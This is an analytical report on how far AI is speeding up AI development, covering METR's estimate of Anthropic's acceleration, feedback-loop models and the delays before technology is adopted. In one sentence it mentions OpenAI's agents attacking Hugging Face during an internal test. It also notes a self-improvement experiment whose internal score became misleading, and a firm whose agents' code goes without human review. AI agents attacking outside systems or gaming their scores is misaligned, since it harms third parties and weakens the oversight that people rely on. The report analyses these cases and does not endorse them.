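An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond one task and successors inherit it, so a chatbot that corrects its own answer doesn't qualify. The researchers expected AI to progress through the levels faster in software engineering than in robotics or scientific discovery, but gave no timetable.

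The Darwin Gödel Machine fits the second level fairly well, since its agents choose their own upgrades. A-Evolve-Training is harder to place because its planning agent revised the research method, which sounds like the fifth level, but only within rules that people had fixed. A single scale mixes how much freedom a system has with how well it uses that freedom. Zhou and colleagues avoid some of this confusion in their scale for robots by reserving the top level for systems whose gains have been shown to grow from one update to the next.

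Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, dismissed the idea that AI would start producing better and better AIs by itself as "nonsense" in Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*. He pointed out that programs that improve through feedback have existed for decades, and said real recursive self-improvement would require a system to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world.

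He is right that improvement through feedback is not new. The experiments also support his doubts about independence, since people supplied the tests, the starting code and the chips. But his condition about hardware is too strict, because better software alone can speed up AI research for a time. A-Evolve-Training also improved a model's training, though not that of the models that ran it. Real-world testing is the more serious obstacle, at least for abilities that no automatic test can measure.

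Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at the University of Oxford, told Live Science that responsibility might pass to AI so gradually that no model would clearly be the last one built by humans.

### From short rounds to long ones

When experiments are small, a failed attempt wastes little time. The Darwin Gödel Machine tried 80 new agents in two weeks. If each agent had needed a three-month pretraining run, with two running at a time, the search would have taken ten years. Some automated research on very small models limits each experiment to five minutes, so almost 26,000 experiments can run one after another in the time of a single 90-day run. Researchers can also repeat a five-minute run to average out random variation, which they can't do with a three-month run.

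A developer would search with small runs first. This works well for improvements like AlphaEvolve's, because faster multiplication is useful in a model of any size. Searching for training recipes this way is riskier. In A-Evolve-Training, the internal score became misleading by the third round, even though it came from the same model and the same kind of puzzle as the leaderboard. If a small test misled a frontier developer in the same way, it might find out only after months of training.

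The flattening gains don't show that gains would also flatten if each round produced a new frontier model. Most of these experiments kept the base model fixed, and some used models that are now far behind the best. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's failure to find further improvements is weak evidence of what a much better model would find. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times (*Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, 2026) that past efforts to have models improve new AI systems had brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, thinks companies are now much closer to such leaps. He cites the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI does, but that share doesn't measure how much each new model improves on the last.

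The experiments are also a poor guide to speed, because an agent can use its own new tools within hours. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the strength of the feedback and its delay as separate quantities, so a loop in which each round requires a new frontier model could gain as much per round and still be far slower.

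## How much AI now speeds up AI development

Small experiments can't show how much AI speeds up work at a leading developer, where people, chips and existing models all contribute to the next model at once. Measuring that requires data from inside the companies. According to figures from Anthropic, by the autumn of 2026 its models led about a quarter of its research, its staff felt about 12 times as productive with AI as without it, and its models were improving about twice as fast as before. These figures could all be true, even though they seem to conflict, because they measure different things.

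### Code, research, uplift and acceleration

The share of code written by AI is easy to count but is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up development. If a model writes what an engineer would have written anyway, its share can reach 80% without the engineer getting any more done. The share of research led by AI, with people supervising, is a better measure of AI's independence. But a model could lead a quarter of the research and do it no faster than the staff would have.

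Uplift is how much more a person or team produces with AI than without it. Its size depends on whether people measure speed or value. METR gives the example of a researcher who uses AI to build an interactive data dashboard. The dashboard would have taken far longer to build by hand, so the gain in speed is large, but the gain in value is small if the project hardly needed one. METR suspects that people asked about AI's benefits often think of speed, although the question is usually meant to measure value.

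Acceleration is the pace of capability progress divided by its pace in an earlier period. It is usually much smaller than uplift, as an invented example shows. Suppose AI writes most of a company's code and engineers merge eight times as much of it as before. Coding is half of a researcher's job, and research output rises with the square root of the amount of code, so uplift is $\sqrt{8} \approx 2.8$. Experiments need chips as well as people, and the company has no more chips than before. If labour has a weight of one-third, as in Ho and Whitfill's estimate, software progress becomes $2.8^{1/3} \approx 1.4$ times as fast. Finally, suppose that half of all capability gains used to come from larger training runs, which continue to grow at the old rate. The acceleration is then

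$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1.4 = 1.2$$

An eightfold increase in code has made AI progress 20% faster. Different weights would change the 20% figure, but the gain shrinks between code and total work done unless coding is the whole job, and again between work done and progress unless labour is the only thing that limits progress.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a more generous best guess, that AI progress would become 1.75 times as fast if everyone at a developer worked four times as fast.

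### What the companies report about themselves

Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. This rate had been constant for the company's first four years. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026, when models could work alone for longer. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

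Even so, Kwa (2026) argues that the increase in code implies a large uplift. He assumes a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, and applies several standard economic models of how coding contributes to research. In all of them, coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with him, and only Claude has checked his mathematics. The assumption about conciseness matters a lot. If agents use twice as many lines to do the same thing, the real increase in code is fourfold rather than eightfold, and the uplift in the example above falls from 2.8 to 2.

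Anthropic's automation index, which measures the share of its AI research and development that Claude leads, rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and a model may be too generous about work by other versions of itself. The blogger thezvi reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that Benjamin Todd extended the trend and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. A straight line from 1% in February to 26% in August reaches 50% in early 2027, while an S-shaped curve through the same points reaches it in October 2026.

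OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct the work and set priorities. People had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that its agents completed. The company hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028. The intern is a milestone in what AI can do, but OpenAI could have reached it without its models improving any faster.

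Naam's more sceptical reading of OpenAI's data is that the company's results on real research tasks were flat in 2026. This is hard to reconcile with the jump in Anthropic's automation index, though the two companies measure different work, each with its own metric.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Until November 2026, nearly all estimates of how much AI speeds up AI development came from the AI companies themselves. On 5 November, METR published the results of an investigation at Anthropic. Its staff had worked there from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 people and studied test scores for unreleased models, training compute, spending on agents, and records of how quickly pretraining and reinforcement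 learning had become more efficient. Anthropic withheld a little information that it considered too sensitive.

The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one scale. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Overall, METR judged that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. Some team members disagreed, but most of those who worked on the project accepted the estimate. They had expected a smaller speedup because research has diminishing returns and progress depends on computing power, so a large acceleration would need a remarkable increase in something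 else.

METR also considered what might slow Anthropic down over the next 12 months. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data. But its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as more information came in, so it was not confident in this finding.

METR's estimate of the acceleration is higher than the factor of 1.7 given in the system card that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure includes newer models that Anthropic had not yet released. The estimate depends partly on the three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, which The Indian Express lists under the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, found no sustained doubling, though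 thezvi reports that its estimate was at least 1.5.

### How firm the doubling is

A few models can greatly change a trend measured over only a year. METR repeated its calculation with other reasonable choices and got results from 1.1 to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the acceleration was 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR said the gap might exist because Anthropic's scores in the earlier period might have been too low, or because its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

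Anthropic's scores might also have jumped once and then kept rising at their old pace. The obvious candidate is Claude Mythos, the first of a new family of models above Opus. Thezvi concedes that the public models alone could support a case for a single jump at Mythos with no other change. METR rejected this explanation once it had the unreleased models.

A combination of a one-time jump and faster progress is harder to reject. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph with different selections of models, and the points fit quite well with a jump at Mythos followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace. Which explanation is right affects forecasts. On METR's trend, Anthropic's models gain about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 a year before October 2025. If the extra points all came from one jump, the models would gain about 15 again over the next year. On dprkay's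 mixed reading, they would gain about 25.

In the newest data, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 have the same dates as two public models. In the same post, dprkay therefore suspects that each shares a pretrained base with the public model of the same date. If so, METR has fewer independent observations than there are points on the graph.

The choice of baseline could also make the acceleration look too large. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* describes an earlier acceleration across the industry, which seems to have begun with the release of reasoning models in 2024. METR's baseline starts in March 2024, so it includes some months before that change. If this made the baseline pace 20% too low, the 1.9 would fall to about 1.6.

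Epoch AI found acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify. The same doubt applies to METR's result. Chan and Huamani point out in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that AECI consists of tasks that a program or another model can grade. We therefore can't assume that AI's ability to choose its own research questions is also improving twice as fast.

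The index could also be too low. METR found signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months. It also found cases where AECI had grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects.

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| Ryan Greenblatt's forecast for 2026, as thezvi reports it | 1.15 to 1.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card | at least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
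| METR, Anthropic's models including unreleased ones | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR, range across other choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| dprkay, after allowing for a jump at Mythos | 1.63 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

All of these estimates are above 1, so some acceleration is very likely. But most of them use much the same data, so their agreement is less convincing than if they were independent. The evidence for a full doubling is noticeably weaker.

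### How much of it comes from AI

Anthropic's models might be improving faster for reasons unrelated to AI doing research. METR was confident in ruling out one such reason, faster growth in training compute. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration in October 2026, perhaps 80%, but called this guess very uncertain.

If AI accounts for 80% of an acceleration from 1 to 1.9, it contributes a factor of about 1.7. Redwood Research's author expected almost exactly that from staff working four times as fast, but did not believe they were. The post, written when Mythos was new, estimated that AI made Anthropic's staff about 1.55 times as fast, and said well-informed employees would put the figure closer to 1.5 than to 4. If the figure had been 4, the author would have cut the median forecast for an automated coder from four years away to about 1.3 years.

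So either the newer models help researchers far more than Redwood Research thought Mythos did, or a given uplift speeds up progress more than the conversion allows, or causes other than AI explain more of the acceleration than METR guessed. The first explanation is the most natural, because Anthropic finished three more models in the meantime. The third deserves more attention than it has received, because METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. Those causes could include staff numbers, a few unusually good ideas and fixes to old mistakes, none of which would show up as training compute. For AI to account for 80% of the acceleration now, the other causes must have weakened, or AI's contribution must have grown to about four times theirs within a year.

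METR's interviews suggest that people still did the research, with AI as an assistant. Staff told METR that AI working entirely by itself contributed much less, although there were signs that it would soon contribute more. The doubling is therefore poor evidence of how fast research would go without people.

Anthropic's staff gave much larger figures. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's best internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, twice what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treated the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered with little effort and because speeding up individuals does not speed up the company by the same amount. In May, METR had already criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse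 questions and framing.

The polls are closer to the benchmark result than they look. A rule that turns an uplift of 4 into an acceleration of 1.75 would turn an uplift of 12 into about 2.7, which is within METR's range. But it would turn an uplift of 2 into 1.3, which is also within the range, so the benchmark scores can't show whether the staff were roughly right or exaggerating sixfold.

### Evidence that the public cannot see

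METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything not already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could disclose the cuts and which conclusions depended on the missing evidence. METR admits that the public therefore has to trust its judgment more than it should have to on such an important question.

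METR's figure is uncertain even for readers who trust METR, because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations and the researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another group with the same access might have reached a different figure, though probably one inside METR's wide range.

Anthropic treats a doubling of progress as a "dramatic acceleration", which is a threshold in its safety policy. Its public risk report in August described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed 2. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied 1.97. Both versions are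 consistent with the numbers, but a reader of the public one would have thought the threshold was further away.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. A threshold of 2 is hard to enforce when the estimate is this uncertain, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and the true figure could be above or below 2.

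Anthropic also had money at stake, because it planned to list its shares later in November, in what could be the largest such offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Investors may like to hear that a company's products are improving twice as fast as before. Regulators and a worried public may not, and Amodei had called for the industry to slow down only weeks earlier, so the company also had reasons to prefer a low figure. METR thought Anthropic's own August report erred on the low side, which counts against the suspicion that the doubling is advertising. METR is funded by donations and took no payment from Anthropic, but it used free access to the company's models for the analysis.

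Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic who leads much of its safety work, replied on the day of publication. He wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what was behind the speedup would have revealed commercial secrets and increased the danger by helping other developers go faster. He promised a report within weeks with Anthropic's own analysis of the pace of progress and of where it stood against its safety policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

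His argument about other developers is reasonable for the details of particular training methods. It is much weaker for basic figures, such as how the acceleration changed from quarter to quarter, because these would help outsiders a lot but rivals very little.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself

Even if a company's models improve twice as fast as before, that progress may still depend entirely on hiring more people and buying more chips. The feedback loop between AI and AI research sustains itself only if progress would continue at the same pace, or speed up, without these additions. A paper by Tom Cunningham and colleagues, which he and Parker Whitfill introduced in a July 2026 note for METR, models how AI may speed up AI research and whether the feedback could become strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

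The standard equation for research progress gives a rough idea of how strong that is. Suppose effective research labour is

$$L = H A^{e}$$

where $A$ is software efficiency and $H$ is everything that comes from outside the loop, such as new staff. The exponent $e$ measures how much better software helps the researchers. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, $e$ would be 1. While people do most of it, $e$ is lower. If $H$ grows at a steady rate $h$, software efficiency settles into steady growth at a rate $g$ that satisfies $\lambda(h + eg) = \beta g$. With $r = \lambda/\beta$, this gives

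$$g = \frac{rh}{1 - re}$$

Without feedback, the rate would be $rh$, so the feedback multiplies the rate by $1/(1-s)$, where $s = re$ is the strength of the loop. If $s$ is 0.5, each gain in efficiency leads to another half as large, then one a quarter as large as the original, and so on, for a total of twice the original gain. As $s$ approaches 1, the total grows without limit, and at 1 the loop sustains itself without outside growth.

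| Acceleration caused by AI | Strength of the loop, $s$ | How much stronger it must become to sustain itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 11 times |
| 1.25 | 0.2 | 5 times |
| 1.7 | 0.41 | 2.4 times |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.5 times |

A doubled pace thus corresponds to a loop about halfway to sustaining itself. With METR's central figures, AI itself speeds up development by a factor of about 1.7, and the loop would have to become 2.4 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam estimated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong, which corresponds to a speedup factor of only 1.1 to 1.25. The two estimates agree only if the true value is at the bottom of METR's range. If development were 1.3 times as fast and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI's contribution would be a factor of 1.24, and Naam's lower figure would be about right.

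METR's findings therefore give good reason to doubt that the loop is as weak as Naam thinks, but they don't show that it sustains itself. They may not even show that it is halfway to sustaining itself, because the formula describes the pace once it has settled. A year of measurements, taken while the tools were improving quickly, can't distinguish lasting feedback from a temporary boost that fades as ideas get harder to find.

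As AI takes over more of the work, $e$ should rise towards 1 and strengthen the loop, which is the main reason to expect further acceleration. A shortage of chips for experiments would weaken the loop by lowering $r$. With Ho and Whitfill's full reduction for fixed compute, $r$ for language models is 0.63, so the loop would stay below the threshold even if AI did all the work.

METR's failure to find a bottleneck doesn't resolve that objection. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but Anthropic's supply of chips could still grow, whereas in a software intelligence explosion it would stay fixed. A better test would compare research teams whose computing budgets stayed the same while their AI tools improved. If their progress kept speeding up for several generations, the loop would be close to sustaining itself. Anthropic has the staff, the chips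 and much of the data for such a comparison.

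## From a usable model to technology in use

Anthropic's models may be improving twice as fast as before, but that changes little outside the company until people put them to work. The time this takes is the adoption delay, $D$ in the sum for the whole timeline, and it can have up to five parts:

$$D = D_{\text{release}} + D_{\text{uptake}} + D_{\text{reorganisation}} + D_{\text{testing}} + D_{\text{building}}$$

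| Part | What happens | How better AI could shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Public release | The developer tests the model and makes it available | By doing some of the testing |
| Uptake | People and firms start to use it | By being easier to use and more worth paying for |
| Reorganisation | Firms change jobs, procedures and rules to suit it | By planning the changes and doing more of the work itself |
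| Physical testing | Researchers try out its designs on materials, machines or patients | By choosing better experiments and simulating some of them |
| Building | Firms put up plants and make the product in quantity | By designing the plants and, eventually, running robots |

Few uses need all five, and the parts can overlap. A programmer can benefit from a better coding model on the day it comes out. If the same model helps design a drug, the drug still has to go through laboratory tests, trials and manufacture, and then doctors have to start prescribing it.

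### Why factories took decades to use electric motors

Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882. Yet in 1899, according to David (1990), electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and only 3% of homes had electric light. Both figures reached 50% roughly two decades later. David, an economic historian, remarked that an observer in 1900 might have seen electric dynamos "everywhere but in the productivity statistics". The economist Robert Solow had made the same remark about computers in 1987.

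David's main explanation was that factory owners already had plants that worked. Suppose an old steam plant costs $100 a year to run, while an electric one costs $70 a year to run and another $40 a year to pay off. Switching would raise the yearly cost to $110, so the owner waits. When the steam plant wears out, a new one would cost $130 a year ($100 to run and $30 to pay off), so electricity becomes cheaper. If plants last 40 years and owners switch only when theirs wear out, it takes 20 years for half of them to switch, even if everyone agrees from the start that a new factory should be electric.

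The first factories to switch to electricity also gained little. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. Owners at first replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, as Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* describes. In the 1920s factories began to adopt "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor. Machines no longer had to stand near a shaft, so owners could arrange them in the order of the work. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, dates the whole change to 1880–1930. He considers the energy it saved less important than the extra output from the same labour and equipment.

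A firm that gives its staff a chatbot and changes nothing else resembles the factory owner who replaced only the engine. But AI doesn't require a new building, and a subscription is cheap, so the cost of scrapping a working plant explains less of the delay than it did for factories. The closest equivalent is old software and procedures, which a firm can replace faster than it could replace a factory.

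Reorganising can also make productivity look worse before it looks better. In *The Productivity J-Curve*, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018) attribute this to the investments that a new general-purpose technology needs, such as new procedures and training, which national accounts measure poorly. The accounts therefore understate productivity in the early years, when firms are making these investments, and overstate it later, when firms benefit from them.

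In a hypothetical firm, 100 workers make 100 units a day. The firm moves 10 of them to redesigning the work, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity falls 10%, although those 10 people are producing something valuable. When they return a year later, the new procedures let all 100 make 120 units a day. Productivity then appears to rise by a third, but the real improvement is 20%.

Counting hidden investments of this kind, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that American productivity was 11.3% higher than the official measure at the end of 2004 and 15.9% higher at the end of 2017. In 2018 they found only a small effect from AI, though it was growing. Weak productivity statistics are therefore poor evidence that AI is failing. But a technology that never raised productivity would look much the same in its first few years, which weakens the J-curve as a defence of AI.

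### The argument that AI is a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will follow the older pattern and take decades to transform the economy. They count major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal" too.

*AI as Normal Technology* starts from the premise that a better model has no economic effect by itself. Developers have to turn the method into products, people have to adopt them, and organisations and laws have to adapt. Each stage limits how fast this can happen. Narayanan's slides illustrate the stages with software. Language models are the method, an AI code editor is a product, and people who make simple apps with it are the early adopters. The last stage might be software that adapts to each user.

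Adoption is slowest where mistakes can hurt people. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier listed about 50 uses of AI to make decisions about individuals by predicting what they would do, such as whether they would commit a crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. A more modern tool shows why caution can be sensible. Epic, a health-software company, sold a system to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do once they suspect sepsis.

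Narayanan and Kapoor argue that elsewhere the limit is how fast people and organisations change their habits. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The same study estimated a labour productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points, equivalent to making each of those hours a quarter more productive. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults three years after the first mass-market model, but they cost far more than chatbots, and the comparison doesn't account for how much people used either.

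Their next premise concerns how AI learns to do a job. AlphaZero could play millions of games against itself, but a self-driving car has to learn on roads, where a crash can kill someone. Developers could therefore expand testing only a little each round, and the process took over two decades. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so a model may have to learn it separately in each firm. New knowledge about medicine or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies limit for good reasons.

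They also doubt that benchmarks show how useful a model is. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests knowledge, which language models are good at recalling. A lawyer's more difficult work, such as preparing a filing, has no single right answer and is much harder to grade.

Finally, they expect work to shift away from whatever AI can do. When a task becomes cheap to automate, its value falls and people turn to other tasks, some of which don't exist yet. There would then be no single moment when AI took over most of the economy.

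If these premises hold, Narayanan and Kapoor say, the effects will be slow even if AI research speeds up without limit. They repeated this in September 2025 in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, arguing that self-improvement cannot remove obstacles outside the AI system. Their example was air traffic control, which still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In a footnote, they conceded that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement is achieved.

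The premises about safety and experiments are the most convincing, because they don't depend on how clever the model is. The premise about habits is weaker, since a tool that does a whole job requires less change from its users than one that helps with part of it. The claim that risks arise when AI is deployed, not when it is developed, already has a clear counterexample in the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, which happened during an internal test, before any customer was involved.

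### Why AI might spread faster than electricity

A developer can put a new model in front of hundreds of millions of people within hours, whereas electricity needed wires to every building. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that "deployment is not diffusion", because people take much longer to change what they do than to get access. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users tried them on any given day. ChatGPT gained its first 100 million users in about two months, but had apparently only doubled that number a year later.

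Programming is the best counterexample to slow adoption. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) used a program trained to recognise AI-written code on more than 30 million changes by 160,097 developers, and estimated that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company where the share of code changes labelled as AI-written rose from almost nothing to about 90% in roughly a year. By comparison, electric motors took around two decades to go from 5% of factory power to half. However, the company was unusually keen on AI, and programmers can test what a model gives them.

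Another reply is that AI can do much of the adapting itself. A good enough model could study a firm's procedures, rewrite its old software and train its staff, whereas an electric motor couldn't redesign the factory around it. OECD's *The goals and practices of institutions supporting the diffusion of artificial intelligence* reports that, according to these institutions, managers are unsure whether AI will be profitable and often can't see what to use it for. Many firms also lack skills or usable data, and some worry about regulation. Better AI could supply the skills and tidy the data, and seeing a competitor profit would soon persuade the managers, but firms would still need any permission that regulation requires.

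People still do much of this work. OpenAI has sent engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to fit its models to their needs. But a new firm can build its procedures around AI from the start, as the owner of a new factory could put a motor on every machine. If such firms grow quickly, the delay depends less on how fast old firms change than on how fast they lose business. *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues more generally that AI's effects may be gradual only at first, so a gradual start does not show that AI resembles past technologies.

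The most serious reply is that AI companies need no customers before they can use a new model and, as Chan and colleagues point out, can use it in their own research almost at once. For that use, $D$ is close to zero, apart from any waiting period the company imposes on itself. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this and still be right about hospitals and factories. But the gap between the best models and those in use would then widen, and a firm that finished reorganising after five years could switch straight to a far better model than the one it had planned for. Strictly regulated fields would benefit less if each approval covered only the version that regulators had tested.

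### Where the extra code goes

If better tools led directly to more output, the effect should appear first in programming. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people were using such tools privately.

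Three kinds of coding tool arrived in turn. Autocomplete suggests the next piece of code, interactive agents write code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work alone on assigned tasks. Developers using autocomplete made 40% more commits (saved sets of code changes). Adding interactive agents raised the gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents raised it to 180%. The table shows the combined gain at each stage from writing code to releasing software.

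| What developers produced | With all three kinds of tool, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by the human work needed at each stage, which extra code can't easily replace. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where 0 would mean that code and human effort are useful only in fixed proportions. In the formula that combined experiment compute with researchers, this corresponds to $\rho = -3$. If code $X$ and human effort $H$ have equal weight, the output of a stage is

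$$F = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

With $H$ fixed, even unlimited code raises output by only a factor of $2^{1/3} \approx 1.26$. If that output feeds into another stage of the same kind, the final gain is about 10%. The real gain in releases was larger, probably because agents also help with the later stages.

More releases did not lead to more use either. Across four large app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, the number of new apps rose in total from mid-2025, sharply in Apple's store and hardly at all on SourceForge. But total use of new apps in their first three months did not increase in any of the four, and a growing share had almost no users. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the extra apps are bad or people just need longer to find them. The data also leave out business software and programs that firms write for their own use,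 where a large gain could most easily go unnoticed.

He and colleagues used the internal records of a company that sells software to other businesses to analyse 196,212 code changes by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of finished code changes per engineer within a year. The company paid for unlimited use of the tools.

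Output per engineer barely changed when the order came. Each developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with experience, and the company came close to its target in the tenth month. Under the strictest controls, AI multiplied output by 1.5 at the levels of use observed, and by 2 only after about nine months of use. Longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start, and He and colleagues treat the company as an upper bound for the industry.

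The gains were concentrated in code repositories created since 2022, and older ones saw little benefit, much as electric motors helped new factories most. The bottleneck moved to code review, in which a second programmer checks each change before it goes into the product. Each reviewer's load doubled. Automated reviewers soon covered more changes than people did, and a growing share of the remaining human reviews were approvals without comment. Developers still had to undo or repair changes at about the same rate, which suggests that the lighter checks did little immediate harm.

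When developers write code slightly faster than reviewers can check it, long delays can build up. If reviewers can handle 100 changes a week and developers submit 120, the backlog grows by 20 a week. After half a year, each new change waits about five weeks. A company can avoid this by hiring reviewers, writing less code or letting AI do the reviewing. The software company StrongDM chose AI review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes the company's instruction to its agents that code "must not be reviewed by humans". That removes the delay, but it leaves nobody to notice faults that the automated reviewers miss.

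### Whether discoveries have sped up

Technology also depends on new knowledge, and METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for signs that discovery has sped up. The note uses only public data up to August 2026. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR's staff then checked the work as well as they could. The note treats January 2026 as the point at which a change might become visible.

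Discoveries of security flaws in software have sped up sharply. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 6 flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. AI found at least 18 of those 39. The data-transfer program cURL disclosed 9 flaws in 2025 and 36 by late June 2026. The number of more serious flaws grew less, as did the number that attackers exploited. In the first half of 2026, the security firm VulnCheck counted 45% more disclosed flaws than in the previous six months, but only 10% more that attackers had exploited. Attackers may still catch up, since they often exploit a flaw months or years after its disclosure.

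Mathematics has probably sped up too, although the evidence is harder to interpret. Monthly submissions of new combinatorics papers roughly doubled between January and July 2026, and AI helped to solve three problems that were already on well-known lists. But more papers need not mean more results. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) found that research papers contained no more figures, tables or theorems than before, and that the fastest growth was in papers about AI.

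In the third area, algorithmic efficiency, METR found no clear speedup. It examined seven long-running series that track progress, including those for the chess program Stockfish, software for scheduling and planning problems, and a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. AI had contributed five improvements to the training contest, but they accounted for a fairly small part of its overall progress. Stockfish had gained about 50 Elo points a year since 2013, with no change of pace.

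This is surprising, because a computer can easily check such improvements, and easy checking is what makes unreliable models useful. METR suggests that people may simply have spent much more on finding security flaws. Some problems may also suit language models better, or AI companies may be keeping their best improvements secret. Secrecy is plausible for training methods, given how fast Anthropic's models have improved, but it is a poor explanation for why progress on a free chess program hasn't sped up. In any case, easily checked improvements are not enough to make a field speed up.

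### Work that takes time in the physical world

New drugs, materials and machines need physical tests, and faster thinking doesn't make cells divide or metal wear out any sooner. Suppose 80% of the time in a development project goes on work that nobody can shorten. If AI does the other 20% infinitely fast, the whole project becomes

$$\frac{1}{0.8 + 0} = 1.25$$

times as fast. A ten-year project would take eight years. This is the same rule that limits AI research when people keep a share of the tasks, but here the remaining share belongs to nature, builders and regulators, so a more capable model can't simply take it over.

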